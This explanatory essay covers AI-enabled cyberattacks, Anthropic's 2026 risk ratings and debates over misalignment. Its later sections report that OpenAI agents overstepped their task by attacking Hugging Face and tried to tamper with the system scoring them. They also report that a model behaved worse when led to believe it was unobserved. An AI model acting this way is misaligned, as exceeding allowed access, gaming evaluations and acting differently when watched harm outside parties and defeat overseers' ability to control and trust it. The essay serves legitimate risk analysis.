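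Safeguards can lapse unnoticed, even at a company that takes the danger of biological and chemical weapons very seriously. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reader's summary, says that Anthropic overlooked an eleven-month gap in its biological and chemical filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* apparently describes the same gap. Contractors are much less likely than the general public to want a weapon, so the risk was probably small.

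Withholding a model keeps it from ordinary criminals for a while, but does not protect anyone from what it does inside the company that developed it. Axios reports that Anthropic had developed a stronger model, "Model 2", by the summer of 2026 and had no plans to release it. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic's researchers used it heavily. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased.

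A third reason a capable model might do no harm is that it has no inclination to. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses all three reasons in its argument on misalignment. It claims that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that hidden and severe misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably contain most of the harm if it occurred anyway. A good disposition helps less against misuse than against unprompted break-ins, because attackers can lie about what they are doing, as GTG-1002 did.

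### Why cyberattacks are missing from Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's February report rated the risk from its models in four categories. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by the models and for the production of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low", with substantial uncertainty, for novel weapons. None of the four categories covered cyberattacks by criminals or states, although the company had reported GTG-1002 three months earlier.

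The report covers "catastrophic risk", a term Anthropic uses for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. These harms are more severe than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Intrusions could therefore do a great deal of serious harm even with low ratings in these four categories.

Anthropic's criteria for choosing threats also suggest why it left cyberattacks out. It prioritizes threats that combine high damage with high likelihood, and those that come with little early warning. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have done less damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Cyberattacks have rarely killed people, and the campaigns since 2025 have given plenty of warning. The dispute is about whether AI will change the historical pattern.

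The August report raised two of the four ratings, though none above "low". SC Media says Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for misaligned models. Mowshowitz puts more weight on uncertainty. In his reading, Anthropic's claims alone would have supported "very low", but the company chose "low" because it was less sure of them.

Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true "for now" that current models lack strong covert abilities, and that the expected harm from their known misbehaviour is low if one counts only catastrophes. But he calls it "odd, even now" to leave out cyber risks. He understands the argument that these risks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice a company has to deal with them.

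His other complaint is that developers adjust their rules as models approach them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. The narrower wording may be justified, but a reader who sees only that the threshold hasn't been crossed would miss how much the models have changed.

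### How Amodei's view changed during 2026

In January Amodei wrote that AI-led cyberattacks had happened "in the wild" and at a large scale. He expected them to become the main form of cyberattack and a serious threat to computer systems around the world. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his view that people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He nevertheless ranked cyberattacks below biological weapons because they were much less likely to kill people and there was at least some hope that defenders could keep up if they invested enough.

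Amodei's tone had changed by June, after Mythos Preview. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "now the risks are clearly here" and that transparency rules were no longer enough. He wanted mandatory outside tests of the most powerful models in four areas, including cybersecurity, and a government with the power to block a release. His company's August report again left cyberattacks out of its main categories. The two positions are consistent if cyberattacks threaten public safety but not humanity as a whole, a distinction he drew in his essay.

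In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither reason involved a campaign by criminals or spies, though he listed misuse for cyberattacks among the risks.

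Amodei accepted that the Hugging Face attack had done minimal economic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be catastrophic on the scale used here. He did not give a worked-out estimate, and his worry implies that the agents of summer 2026 were not yet capable enough to do this. He has therefore kept the 2025 judgment about catastrophic harm but expects it to stop being true soon. In November he still called a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

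### Old methods and basic security

People who think AI gives attackers only modest help can accept nearly every fact in the reports since 2025. Most of the attackers relied on poor security, and even the hardest simulated network had no human defenders. On this view, AI speeds up old methods, and an organisation with good basic security can still stop most attacks.

Some who share this view also fear an overreaction. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that too few people with practical security experience are involved in decisions about such models. He cites the 1990s disputes over encryption as an example of the harm done by overregulating a technology used for both attack and defence.

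*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), offers a broader theory that fits this position. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. Thompson, summarising their argument, adds that it is normal for a technology to start an arms race between offence and defence, as happened with computer viruses and antivirus software. The campaigns do not refute this view, since normal technologies can also do serious harm.

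Their argument about timing is easier to test. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they distinguish a technology's invention from its development into useful products and its spread through society, which is usually slow. A law firm, for example, has to be persuaded to adopt a new research tool. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said that people should take AI seriously but disputed claims that it would transform the world within a year or two.

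Attackers moved faster than this would suggest. Within a year of GTG-1002's campaign, others were using attack frameworks that anyone could download. Criminals don't have to go through procurement or worry about liability. Defenders are more like the law firm, so slow diffusion may hurt defence more than attack. This makes the theory less reassuring, but it isn't evidence against the theory itself. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be right but isn't evidence about attackers.

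A better reply is that many organisations don't have basic security. It still stops most of these attacks where it exists, but its absence elsewhere makes it a much weaker reason to expect little harm. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects the best-protected organisations to harden their systems while the "long tail" of others stays unpatched for years. He also thinks one round of improvements won't be enough, because defenders will have to keep investing as fast as the attackers' tools improve. *The Dual Use Gap* doubts that the "us" in claims that AI will defend us includes a three-person company or someone who maintains free software alone.

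### Small gains for many attackers

The second position is that AI already does serious harm, mostly through attacks too ordinary to attract attention. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) supports part of this. It argues that commentators focus too much on AI writing exploits, and that the greater risk is attackers' ability to carry out every stage of an attack faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

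Suppose, with invented figures, that 50,000 criminals each do $1 million of damage a year, and that AI raises this by 5%. The added harm is

50,000 × $1 million × 0.05 = $2.5 billion a year

or nearly as much as the attack on Change Healthcare cost UnitedHealth in 2024, every year. No single investigation would reveal it, because 5% more damage from one criminal is too little to notice.

This argument relies on the 5% figure, which nobody has measured and which can't be calculated from the records of banned accounts or the yearly loss totals. The total gain may also be smaller than the sum of the individual gains, because two gangs that both become faster may compete for the same badly protected companies, and a company that has just been robbed may fix its systems.

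Even so, the claim of serious harm doesn't depend on the sum. The South Korean gang and the Russian espionage group both committed serious thefts of personal records, and both used AI for much of the work. It is uncertain how much they would have stolen without it, so the evidence for AI's share of the harm is much weaker than the evidence for the harm itself.

### Systems with aims of their own

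Some safety researchers think both positions miss the main danger, which is a catastrophe caused by a system that pursues goals nobody gave it and is too capable for people to stop. In the criminal and espionage campaigns, a person chose the goal and the model pursued it, so the campaigns are weak evidence about that danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the most pessimistic version of this view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods may fail on the first system strong enough to do so. If they are right, the good behaviour of current models is not reassuring, because a weak system has little to gain from rebelling. Their argument never depended on current models being dangerous, so the evidence of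 2026 gave them no reason to change their minds.

Amodei's January essay partly supports their distrust of tests. He reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested. But he does not share their conclusion. He wrote in September that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, whereas studying the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

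The disagreement is partly about how smoothly models change. Anthropic argued in its February report that when each model differs only moderately from the last, experience with one is partial evidence about the next. But the ability to write exploits jumped between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months apart. That jump was in ability rather than aims, but in its August report Anthropic lists the possibility of a sudden change in either as a limitation of its argument.

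People also disagree about whether future systems will have coherent aims at all, and the intrusion campaigns don't settle the question. Amodei's essay treats the idea of a model fixed on one narrow goal as a hidden assumption of the pessimists. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, objects that the pessimists reached this idea as a conclusion through careful argument.

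The break-ins during tests are more relevant, but the two companies' cases differ. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected them to real systems. That mistake was dangerous, but it is weak evidence that the models had harmful aims. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was not part of their task and tried to get at the system that scored them. Amodei said they acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". Their behaviour is much closer to what the pessimists predict, although they were apparently still trying to do well on a test.

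According to Mowshowitz, Soares has pointed out that a model can also cause harm through carelessness, for example by starting many other agents without proper checks. This would not count as misalignment under Anthropic's August definition, and it could happen without a criminal being involved. The skills seen in the campaigns matter whatever the model's aims, because an agent that can take over a network on purpose can also badly damage it by mistake.
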